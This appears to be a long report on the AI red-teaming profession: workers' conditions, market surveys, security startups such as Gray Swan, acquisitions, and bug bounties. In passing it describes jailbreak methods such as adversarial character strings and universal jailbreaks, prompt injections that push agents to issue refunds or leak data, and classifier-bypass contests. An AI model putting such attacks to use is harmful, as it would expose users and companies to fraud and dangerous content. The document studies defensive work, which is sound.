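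An outsourced tester on a weather-forecasting system told Ren and colleagues that the red team got the system to produce fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might work as social media promotion. The team also broke into the backend and paused the weather sensors, and the defenders had no way to fix the vulnerability. The managers became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another outsourced tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defending blue team ought to win.

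A red-teamer can be very good at finding flaws but have little influence over what is done about them. Regulation doesn't necessarily help. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would not be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

There were exceptions. Testers of a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counselor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress. One outsourced red team gained standing after it began using ChatGPT to mass-produce test material, and it took over leading the exercises from the blue team.

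### How background shapes what counts as a risk

Twenty of the 22 people in the dataset study treated red-teaming as a search. The space of possible prompts is too large to cover, so the skill is finding the ones that work. They measured attack success rate, how much of the space they had covered, and how different their attacks were from one another. The other two treated red-teaming as classification. They first decided what counted as bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself, and then measured how well they could detect it.

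Classifiers often use the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that really are violations, with recall *R*, the share of violations that get flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose 100 of a bank's chats contain abuse. A detector that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless chats has 80% precision and 80% recall, which gives an F1 score of 0.8. The score is useful for comparing detectors, but it can't reveal a kind of abuse that nobody thought to label. Someone searching freely might find it, but would then have to argue about whether it broke a rule.

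Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to training. They say people from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, tend to search, while people from natural language processing tend to classify. Their data support this only weakly. Fourteen participants listed expertise in language models or language processing, but only two participants overall took the classification view, so at least 12 of the 14 were searchers. The habits of a new research field may matter as much as people's original disciplines.

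The interviews give stronger evidence that early choices about data determine what gets tested. Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually inherited the datasets' definitions of harm. One chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because fake celebrity news seemed less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the well-known HarmBench benchmark because its labels did not match his understanding of copyright. A team building a dataset about social stigmas kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

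Computer scientists were making these policy judgments largely alone. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red-teaming a language model. They seldom specified whom a harmful answer would hurt, such as children or older people. Nineteen tested only single prompts, although some harms appear only over the course of a conversation. Trust-and-safety staff could fill some of these gaps, but the study doesn't show that anyone would pay them to do so.

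One interview participant with a machine-learning background disliked work that was "all about rewriting prompts" because it contributed little technically. That is one person's taste, but it fits the advertisements for research jobs and is a warning for people whose main skill is jailbreaking.

### Is red-teaming following content moderation?

Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, argue that AI companies are repeating the history of social media. Platforms were surprised by what users posted and at first relied on their own employees, who often judged content by gut feeling. Later they handed much of the work to contingent workers with less job security. AI companies also began with their own staff and a few outside experts, and Gillespie and colleagues see growing efforts to shift red-teaming to data-work vendors, often overseas. They expect these workers to have worse conditions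 and few chances of promotion. Their essay draws on earlier research and presents no new data on how much red-teaming has moved to vendors.

The interviews in China support part of this argument. The two participants at outsourcing firms described their work as simulating hackers, which sounds more like security consulting than moderation. The e-commerce engineer's account fits the argument better. The engineer said the volume of AI output had led companies to hand the labeling of harmful content to "a massive, third-party team". In that account, the outsourced workers mainly reviewed model output, while a small internal team designed the attacks.

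The dataset study is a poor test of the argument because people who publish datasets under their own names are unlikely to be anonymous vendor workers. One participant did divide labor in the same way on a small scale, paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether an automated classifier had judged offensive answers correctly.

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a mid-2023 survey of 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI. About 78% were full-time employees and 21% full-time contractors. These figures don't necessarily contradict Gillespie and colleagues, because the researchers recruited partly through vendors and deliberately did not ask who employed each person, so a "full-time employee" could work for an outsourcing firm. Scale AI's center in Texas is a similar case, with workers who are outsourced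 but not overseas.

Of the nine red-teamers in the survey, four also moderated content and labeled data, and another also labeled data. A moderator could therefore start red-teaming without changing employer or title, and a count of job moves would not include that change.

Red-teaming seems to be splitting rather than moving entirely to vendors. At least some companies are outsourcing high-volume review, as happened with content moderation, while people who design attacks have more varied work arrangements. None of these studies tracks the same companies over time, so they can't show how fast this is happening.

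### The psychological cost

A red-teamer often has to imagine being a person who wants harmful material, write the request, and then read the model's response, whereas a moderator looks at material that someone else made. A child-safety expert who had tested models called the red-teamer's experience "dual content exposure" in a workshop that Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) ran for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*.

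Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven red-teamers. One read white-supremacist blogs to learn the language used there and shared it with the team. The researchers found that red-teamers could feel worse the better they were at making a model produce harmful output. They call this moral injury, meaning distress from acting against one's own values.

Red-teamers spent less time on such material than others in the survey. Their median was 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch, while most of the whole group spent 30–40 hours a week, with a median of 3.5 hours at a stretch. Across all 67 people, average sleep was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The survey included only nine red-teamers, too few to show whether shorter exposure makes up for their more active role.

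*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers' active role brings its own risks. Much of its evidence comes from other settings. In one experiment it cites, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the character wasn't real. The response was weaker when participants could communicate with the character only by text, which is how many red-teamers work. The paper also notes that workers in Anthropic's early red-teaming study felt positive about their tasks. Nobody has measured how many red-teamers suffer, though some clearly do.

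The studies differ greatly on how much psychological support workers had. Everyone in the 2023 survey had access to professional help such as therapy, and five of the nine red-teamers used it, compared with 72% of all respondents. Ren and colleagues found that most companies in their study offered no formal support. One tester said that employees had to look after their own mental health. The survey's respondents came through companies willing to pass on an invitation, which may have favored employers with better support.

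Ren and colleagues also argue that the most unpleasant work falls on people with little power. Their evidence about junior staff comes from more than one project, but their evidence about women comes mostly from one participant. This participant said that men testing for AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work when they found it upsetting, and that managers gradually gave the task to women because they thought women were less likely to quit. The account shows how such a pattern can develop in one company, but a sample with two women can't establish that it is typical.

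Some remedies are simple. Two red-teamers told Zhang and colleagues that they worked from a prepared list of prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have invented them. Pendse and colleagues suggest rotating people between projects and borrowing "de-roling" from actors, who use small rituals to separate themselves from a character. A red-teamer might use a different computer profile for attacks and talk with colleagues afterward about how the role felt. Red-teamers at different companies might also be able to support one another, because non-disclosure agreements usually cover the flaws that testers find but may not cover their feelings. These ideas come from other professions, and Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers.

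### What changes in trust and safety

Between March 2024 and January 2025, Kelley and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, held five six-hour workshops that show what trust-and-safety specialists want from AI. The 43 participants came from companies, universities and civil society, and were experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism.

The main problem for the experts interviewed was a lack of capacity. A child-safety expert said workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. Experts also wanted companies to share data and tools, and to write better policies for material that is harmful but legal. Some complained that speculation about future AI was drawing attention and money away from present harms.

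Kelley and colleagues also recommend that companies employ specialists in each kind of abuse and share benchmarks. They want developers to loosen safeguards that hinder defenders. For example, child-safety workers can't use a model that refuses to discuss children at all. Red-teaming could contribute to several of these goals, but the experts did not name it as their main need. A department with these priorities would probably hire red-teamers to test for abuse it already sees, and have less use for misalignment testing.

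No study follows a red team as it moves into trust and safety, but people in different settings describe quite different work. Participants in the dataset study mostly explored freely. At a Chinese social media company, one participant worked in a group of four that checked a comment-writing bot against lists of banned keywords. Each person had a different set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the lists. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received 4,000–5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. These lists reflect Chinese regulation, and companies elsewhere may give testers more freedom. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) notes that instructions for human red-teamers vary considerably and that some include a fixed template for reporting findings.

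Volume also matters more to a trust-and-safety team than to someone exploring freely, who can build a reputation with one new attack. The team needs to know how often each rule fails, in which languages, and whether last month's fix still works, so its testers spend more time on similar prompts and on reviewing answers. One organizer of a red-teaming competition told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that the event had produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Software can do some of this work, but most red-teamers in the China study did not trust the tools they had.

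Two university researchers in China said that red-teamers in their setting report findings directly to regulators. A red-teamer at a company usually has to persuade a product team that wants to meet its launch date.

There is a good case that policy improves the work. The borderline cases that Chouldechova and colleagues found suggest that testers without clear rules will struggle even to count failures. Fixed categories also make gaps in testing visible. One participant in the dataset study chose 22 risk categories in advance and could test each one. Another grouped real conversations into six kinds of risk afterward, which could catch unexpected risks but depended more on the researcher's judgment. Trust-and-safety specialists also know the coded language that abusers use, which a computer scientist might miss. And a product manager would probably find it harder to dismiss a breach of the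 company's own rules than a tester's opinion.

There is also a strong case that policy narrows the work. A tester who checks for banned words will miss a chatbot that politely encourages a customer in debt to give up hope. High volume can also mislead managers. A hate-speech expert told Kelley and colleagues of a fear that AI would take the obvious cases and leave people with the ambiguous ones. Executives looking at a spreadsheet would then see machines catching the worst material and decide they no longer needed the people.

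It matters a great deal whether a company's policy only defines what counts as a failure or also dictates how testers try to cause one. The policies in the keyword jobs did both. Testers who explore freely can also miss failures, however. A manager told the outside expert testing the government chatbot to skip attacks already documented online, assuming engineers had fixed them, but only a retest could confirm that.

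Better policies would do little about launch dates. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red-teamers from the design stage, when changes are cheaper and findings are less threatening. This would require companies to pay testers months before there was a finished product to attack.

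## What surveys and company records show about security firms

A company without its own red team can pay someone else to attack its AI systems. The bank with the customer-service agent could hire a consultancy that already tests websites and networks, or a startup that works only on AI. UK government studies cover both kinds of firm. Publicity about one startup, Gray Swan, also shows how jailbreak research can become a business.

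### How many firms sell AI security

In March 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its first count of firms that protect AI systems, in *AI and software cyber security market analysis*. Researchers shortlisted 303 firms and used a language model to help sort 268 of them by their website text. They judged that 108 clearly offered to protect AI systems, while 147 mainly used AI for ordinary security work. Of the 108, 66 were active in the UK, and 14 of those specialized in AI security.

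DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counted 111 firms, including 32 specialists. The total was 68% more than in the earlier count, but some of that rise may come from better searching. DSIT says better searching partly explains the 20% rise in its count of all UK cybersecurity firms over the same period. A consultancy can also join the list by advertising AI tests before it has sold any. Firms that close drop off the list, so the count leaves out those that tried this business and failed.

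Of the 111 firms, 23 (about 21%) mentioned AI red-teaming or penetration testing online. More offered to secure models (57%) or give advice (43%). DSIT describes red-teaming as a newly distinct category, but it also cut the number of categories from 15 to seven between the two counts, so there is no comparable earlier figure.

The most direct sign of growing demand comes from a consultancy with fewer than ten employees that DSIT's researchers interviewed for the 2026 analysis. The firm tries to get past the safeguards on clients' AI systems, and its AI jobs rose from one in a year to 14 or 15 the next. If each job took one tester two weeks (an invented figure), 15 jobs would fill 30 weeks, nearly enough for a full-time specialist. Another small firm said clients were asking it to penetration-test AI applications they had built. DSIT warns that these interviews are not representative, and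 firms without AI work would have had less to say about it.

### What clients pay

For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), Pye Tait Consulting contacted 127 possible providers of AI security and surveyed 50 of them between November 2025 and January 2026. It also surveyed 200 firms that secure ordinary software. About a third of the AI group had fewer than ten employees, and 30% had 250 or more.

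Pye Tait asked each AI firm to name up to three of its most popular services at each of three stages: design, development, and everything from deployment to retirement. The most common answer was penetration testing, which often included adversarial testing and red-team exercises aimed at a model's behavior. Smaller firms typically offered only one or two AI services, most often penetration testing, so a jailbreaker who joins one will probably have to test ordinary software as well.

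| | AI security | Ordinary software security |
|---|---|---|
| Firms surveyed | 50 | 200 |
| Services in the price question | 236 | 875 |
| Services costing a client £50,000 or more a year | 37% | 7% |
| Services at the cheap end | 35% cost nothing | 39% cost under £5,000 |
| Services sold by annual subscription | 35% | 53% |
| Firms that more client demand would encourage to offer more | 71% | 33% |
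| Firms that new legislation would encourage to offer more | 51% | 55% |

The price percentages are shares of services, not of clients or contracts. A firm could list up to nine services, and one that named penetration testing at all three stages may have been counted three times. Each price is the provider's own estimate of what an average client pays in a year.

Oddly, more than a third of AI services are free. Some firms told Pye Tait they were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so their first clients may be getting free trials. Larger firms may include AI checks in a package the client already pays for. Free services can still give testers work, but they aren't evidence that anyone would pay for a test on its own.

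DSIT gives no separate price for red-teaming, and it would have been hard to produce one. Firms described their services in their own words, and a single "penetration test" might cover a website, a cloud account and a chatbot. With only 50 firms, the sample was too small to compare subgroups. Pye Tait also asked for price bands instead of exact figures, because firms consider prices sensitive. Many firms said they had no average customer, since the price depends on the size of the client, the number of applications and the thoroughness of the test.

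Some consultancies charge by the day. At a hypothetical rate of £1,000 a day, a £50,000 contract would pay for 50 days of work, or two testers for five weeks. A bank might need that much testing for an agent that can move money, but probably not for a chatbot that only gives branch opening hours.

### What would make clients buy more

Among AI security firms, 71% said more demand would encourage them to expand their services, compared with 33% of software security firms. AI security firms therefore seem limited more by a lack of clients than by a lack of skill or staff.

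AI security firms rated clients' interest between 6.2 and 7.2 out of 10, depending on the stage, slightly above the scores for software security. Together with the free services, these scores may mean that many clients want to discuss AI security but have no budget for it yet.

Where interest was high, firms most often said that clients wanted to prevent data breaches. They also often mentioned service disruptions, attacks through suppliers, and regulation. Pye Tait built its questions around the government's code of practice for AI security, so firms had little reason to mention tests for deception or loss of control, and the survey can't show whether clients would buy such tests.

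Half of the AI firms thought legislation would help, and a few suggested that insurers or procurement rules could require AI security. There is some support for this in ordinary cybersecurity, where one small firm interviewed for the 2026 sectoral analysis estimated that 90% of its clients came because a contract required security measures. The firm said clients almost never came because they wanted better security.

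*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with people in government and industry about independent checks on AI systems. Because there were no certificates or agreed standards, government buyers struggled to tell which firms were good, and good firms struggled to prove it. Buyers often used their own staff instead, and in policing they tended to return to the same few companies they had already vetted. Defense buyers have unusual secrecy rules, but a bank with no AI specialists would find it just as hard to judge a testing firm.

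A bank that buys an AI agent may never hire a tester if the vendor does the testing. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* (2026) describes one such vendor, ASAPP, which makes AI for customer service. ASAPP uses a tool called Promptfoo to test continuously for more than 50 types of vulnerability, and tracks the attack success rate for every model update. One test checks whether an attacker can push the system into an unauthorized legal or business commitment. ASAPP's security chief said buyers need more than a vendor's word that a system is safe, but when the vendor runs the tests, buyers still have to trust the figures it reports.

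### From a jailbreak to a product

Gray Swan grew out of years of research by Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University into how AI systems fail under attack. In 2023 they found that adding a string of random characters to a request could get past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Developers have since fixed the flaw. The discovery gave them the idea for the company, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile translated from English. OpenAI became Gray Swan's first customer within a month of the company's launch and used its technology to test whether the o1 models would produce violent content and malicious code.

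The founders' research also helped win customers. *Investing in Gray Swan*, by Wing Venture Capital, a backer of the company, says the team published research before it built a product, including benchmarks for harmful outputs, hazardous knowledge and automated jailbreaking. AI developers therefore already knew the team's methods when it began selling to them.

Gray Swan now has three connected products. The first is Arena, a contest platform where more than 15,000 people compete to attack AI models, some of them for prizes. According to the company's funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), Arena has produced more than a million attack "trajectories", or records of how an attack unfolds.

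Gray Swan uses those records to train Shade, an automated attacker that companies can run against their own systems before launch and after each update. It also uses them to train Cygnal, a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful answers or forbidden actions. The bank could use Shade to look for prompt injections that make its agent issue refunds, then use Cygnal to block such refunds when customers are using the agent. Snowflake, a data company, also uses Gray Swan's software. In one test, the software looks for instructions on outside websites that could make Snowflake's agents email confidential earnings figures to an attacker.

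This makes attack data a different business from consulting, where a firm has to send its testers out again for every new client. Gray Swan can use one contestant's attack to inform the model's developer and to improve both Shade and Cygnal, and collecting that attack costs the same however many customers the company has.

But attack data goes out of date. The flaw the founders found in 2023 no longer works, and newer models can resist every attack in a benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Shade failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in one of Gray Swan's tests, where the model operated a computer. A benchmark whose attacks all fail is little help in comparing models' safety, so the company needs new attacks. This is probably why it keeps changing the contests. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists a 2025 contest on attacks hidden in images and another on models' internal reasoning.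 The company also ran one on AI agents for the UK government's AI safety institute, with the US institute as a co-judge.

A million records may also contain far fewer distinct attacks, because Dziemian and colleagues found reusable templates. Link does not say how many different techniques the records cover.

Mindgard, which sells automated red-teaming, also grew out of university research, at Lancaster University. According to DSIT's 2025 analysis, the company raised £3 million in 2023 and a further $8 million in late 2024.

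### Why a system card helps to sell

Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026. Forbes put its value after the deal at $200 million, which assumes that every share is worth what the new investors paid for theirs. At that valuation, they would own about a fifth of the company.

Link's announcement emphasizes that 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. This helps with the problem Karner and colleagues describe. A bank's security chief may not be able to judge a jailbreak tester. A leading AI developer can, and it has a lot to lose from a bad one, so when it names its tester in a public document, the bank can rely on the developer's judgment for free. A partner at Wing said corporate security teams are now holding their own AI systems to the same standard.

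Madrona, the other lead investor, adds in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that Gray Swan was the only outside security partner named in the system card for Claude Mythos. Madrona also says that security chiefs in its advisory network, which has more than a dozen members, saw Gray Swan as the company that would let them deploy agents. Madrona was explaining why it had just invested in Gray Swan.

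A system card shows that a developer found Gray Swan's attacks useful, but not that Cygnal would stop a fraudster from getting a refund out of the bank's agent. Link says Cygnal is faster and more accurate than its competitors, but gives no measurements.

Some of Gray Swan's supporters also have more than one relationship with it. Snowflake is a customer and a business partner, and its venture arm joined the funding round. OpenAI is also a customer, and Kolter joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2024 and chairs the safety committee that oversees OpenAI's major model launches. His board seat makes Gray Swan less independent of OpenAI than an ordinary outside tester would be, although OpenAI first hired the company before he joined.

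The business outside AI labs is still small. Link counts just over 20 customers, including the labs, and Forbes says the labs provide most of the revenue. Madrona reports that annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) grew more than tenfold in two quarters, but it doesn't give the starting figure. Revenue could have grown from $200,000 to over $2 million, for example, or from $2 million to over $20 million. At the lower end, one contract with a large lab could account for most of the growth.

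Irregular, a testing company previously called Pattern Labs, also works for the big AI labs. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired it to examine how people might misuse their models for cyberattacks or fraud.

### Who bought the startups

Many of Gray Swan's competitors now belong to larger companies. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* estimates that eight large security vendors spent more than $2 billion on AI-security startups in 18 months. Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush* puts spending in September 2025 alone at $1.31 billion.

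The sources for individual purchases vary in quality. OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo, the tool that ASAPP uses. CrowdStrike announced that it was buying Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, and Otto (2026) covered the news the same day in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* gives more details from the company's announcements. The seller's law firm, Orrick, confirmed the Protect AI deal in *AI Security Pioneer Protect AI To Be Acquired by Palo Alto Networks* (2025). Details of the other two deals in the table come from a blog post, Huang's *Agentic AI Security*, and a trade publication article, SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

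| Announced | Buyer | Startup | What the startup sold | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for AI models and applications | The company; no breakdown |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Filters and live protection for AI agents | The company; no breakdown |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Automated red-teaming and testing | Product and staff |
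| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | AI security, governance and compliance | Product |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Monitoring of AI agents | Product |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Automated attacks on models and agents | Product and staff |

There were many other deals. Security Careers Help dates Coralogix's purchase of Aporia to December 2024. For 2025 it lists purchases by Tenable, Snyk, SentinelOne, Cato Networks, F5 and Zscaler, and CrowdStrike's purchase of Pangea. SecurityBuzz's *Zscaler’s SPLX Acquisition Marks the Next Phase in AI Lifecycle Security* also names the Tenable, SentinelOne, Zscaler and Pangea deals. Some startups had already bought others. According to KMWorld's *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs*, Protect AI bought SydeLabs, an automated red-teaming specialist. The SydeLabs team's work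 could therefore have had three owners within a few years.

These purchases are still a small share of the security industry's deals. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) described bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of much of 2026. Those tools could include ones that use AI to defend ordinary networks, which have little to do with red-teaming.

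Buyers mostly want to add a startup's software to a product they already sell. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to continue Promptfoo's free open-source version. The AI Track's *OpenAI Promptfoo deal brings AI security tools to Frontier* says Promptfoo's team will also join OpenAI. CrowdStrike will turn Fiddler into a product called Falcon Observe and use Dreadnode's findings to recommend rules for another product, Falcon Guardian.

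CrowdStrike also clearly wanted Dreadnode's people, who will join its Cyber Superintelligence Lab. It will pay for both startups mostly in cash, with some stock that recipients get only if they meet certain conditions. Companies often use such stock to keep key employees after a sale. Attack data is harder to trace than staff or software. Dreadnode's platform includes more than 100 known attack strategies, which CrowdStrike presumably gets with the software.

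OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo puts the tool's users in an awkward position, because a company comparing the safety of OpenAI's models with a rival's would be using a test that OpenAI owns. The open-source version should help, because outsiders can read the code and check for bias.

Most of the known prices come from press reports. Huang puts Lakera at $300 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) says that the parties did not disclose the terms of the Promptfoo deal. The Vanguard USA cites reports of about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode, so CrowdStrike seems to have paid about four times as much for a company that monitors agents as for one that attacks them. Fiddler is five years older than Dreadnode and had raised $100 million, which may explain more of the gap than the difference in skills does.

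Some of what these companies sell resembles misalignment work. Fiddler records an agent's reasoning and actions, and flags changes in its behavior. CrowdStrike has added a "kill switch" that lets an administrator stop a misbehaving agent and cut off its network access. OpenAI says Frontier will test for agents that break company policy, as well as for jailbreaks and prompt injection. A bank that buys these products wants to know when its agent does something wrong, whether the cause is a fraudster, a bug or the model's own behavior. Vendors sell these products as security, and the products don't depend on a theory of why a model might deceive people. Someone who can test for misalignment might find work on such a product, but probably under a different job title.

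### From investment to jobs

Investment is a poor guide to how many people these firms employ. DSIT estimated in 2025 that the UK's 14 AI-security specialists had 277 staff and £68.6 million in revenue, and had raised about £82 million in total from investors. Their revenue per employee is nearly £250,000, compared with about £196,000 across the UK cybersecurity industry. This is surprisingly high for startups, and DSIT calls the estimates indicative.

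If the 32 specialist firms in the 2026 count had the same average number of staff, they would employ about 630 people, or less than 1% of the UK's 69,600 cybersecurity workers. Many of the 630 would be engineers or salespeople, not red-teamers. The other 79 firms on the list include very large companies, and DSIT could not tell how many of their employees worked on AI security.

Gray Swan will hire far fewer red-team engineers than its $40 million could pay for. At the midpoint of the salary range it has advertised, the money would cover about 270 engineers for a year, but it has to last for several years. Link's announcement also lists sales and marketing first among its uses, ahead of closer work with the labs and a larger team.

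A purchase may not create any jobs either. When Dreadnode's team moves to CrowdStrike, the same people will have a different employer. CrowdStrike can sell their software to far more clients than a startup could. The extra sales might pay for more testers, or a small team might be able to serve all the clients. These records leave out startups that ran out of money before anyone bought them, along with their former employees. They may also not show that a startup was failing when it was bought, because one that sells cheaply to avoid closing can announce the deal as cheerfully as one with several bidders.

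## What bug bounties and competitions pay for

A red-teamer who doesn't work for a testing firm can still sell individual findings. Companies that run bug bounties publish what they will and won't pay for. By late 2026, OpenAI would pay up to $50,000 for a way to get its models to answer dangerous biology questions, but it wouldn't pay for getting ChatGPT to use rude language.

### The price lists

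In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could do real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. The first item on its list is prompt injection that makes someone else's agent leak that person's data or do something harmful. The program also pays for reports of agents doing forbidden things on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500, for reporting a severe and consistently reproducible problem and including clear advice on how to fix it.

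OpenAI pays more for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats safeguards across many forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but required answers to only five questions. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of getting each answer would get all five 33% of the time and all ten only 11% of the time. The newer model may have had better safeguards, though, so the prize wasn't necessarily easier to win. In July 2026, OpenAI turned this bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

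Anthropic has also raised its maximum reward for a universal jailbreak, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. In July 2026, Anthropic opened another program for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, but its announcement gives no reward amount.

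Conventional hacking can still pay better. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI's security bounty now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and can pay $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional one.

| Program | What earns a reward | Top reward | Does it have to work repeatedly? | Who can enter |
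|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty, from March 2026 | Agent hijacking and other harmful agent actions, proprietary leaks, account abuse | $7,500 | At least 50% of the time for agent hijacking | Public, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd |
| OpenAI biology bounty, from July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000; smaller awards possible | One technique must beat a set challenge | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
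| Anthropic model safety bounty, rules of March 2026 | New universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Must work reliably across a set of questions | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement; free model access |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreaks, from July 2026 | Jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack help in Fable 5 | Not announced | No fixed rate; a jailbreak that is easier to reproduce rates as more severe | Security researchers, through the bounty platform HackerOne |
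| OpenAI security bounty, from November 2026 | Conventional security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | High-quality reports earn a bonus | Independent researchers |

OpenAI's 50% rule excludes some attacks that would worry the bank with the customer-service agent. A fraudster who can keep trying could use a hidden instruction that works only 10% of the time, but a similar attack on one of OpenAI's own agents would not qualify for a hijacking reward.

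Under the rule, luck can also affect which attacks qualify unless OpenAI runs each one many times. In ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and appearing to qualify. An attack with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and appearing not to qualify.

### Why content misuse earns nothing

OpenAI's safety bounty excludes general content-policy bypasses unless they have a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. For example, it won't pay for bypasses that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Anthropic's public security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though the company invites people to report them by email.

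One likely reason is that such failures have been too easy to find. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that all deployed models could be jailbroken to some extent. A company that paid for every example would spend a lot of money confirming this.

Another reason is that there may be no single thing to fix. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it said that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). An older version of OpenAI's rules offered no money for reporting these problems, though OpenAI might reward academic research in a few cases.

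AI companies are also starting to grade jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other three.

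Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a similar draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the draft before then.

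Anthropic had a strong reason to want better grading. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a single jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls on the company's models. In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (El lado del mal, 2026), the security researcher Chema Alonso calls the new cyber bounty a big change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks, and notes that ChatGPT's bounty still excludes them.

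These rules suggest that content-misuse red-teamers can't readily sell individual findings. They can sell their time much more easily, since TikTok and Scale AI pay people a wage to look for the same kind of failure. Trust-and-safety teams need steady, repeated testing, which they can't get from outsiders who send in whatever they happen to find.

### Anthropic's two classifier trials

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-documented attempt to pay the public for jailbreaks. The classifiers are filters that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic wrote rules about allowed and forbidden content, used Claude to generate many examples from those rules, and trained the filters on the examples.

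In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. This early version of the filters was harder to beat because it refused too many questions, including too many harmless ones to be practical.

The second trial was a public demonstration of the filters from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. Over the next two days, four contestants or teams got detailed answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the four shared $55,000.

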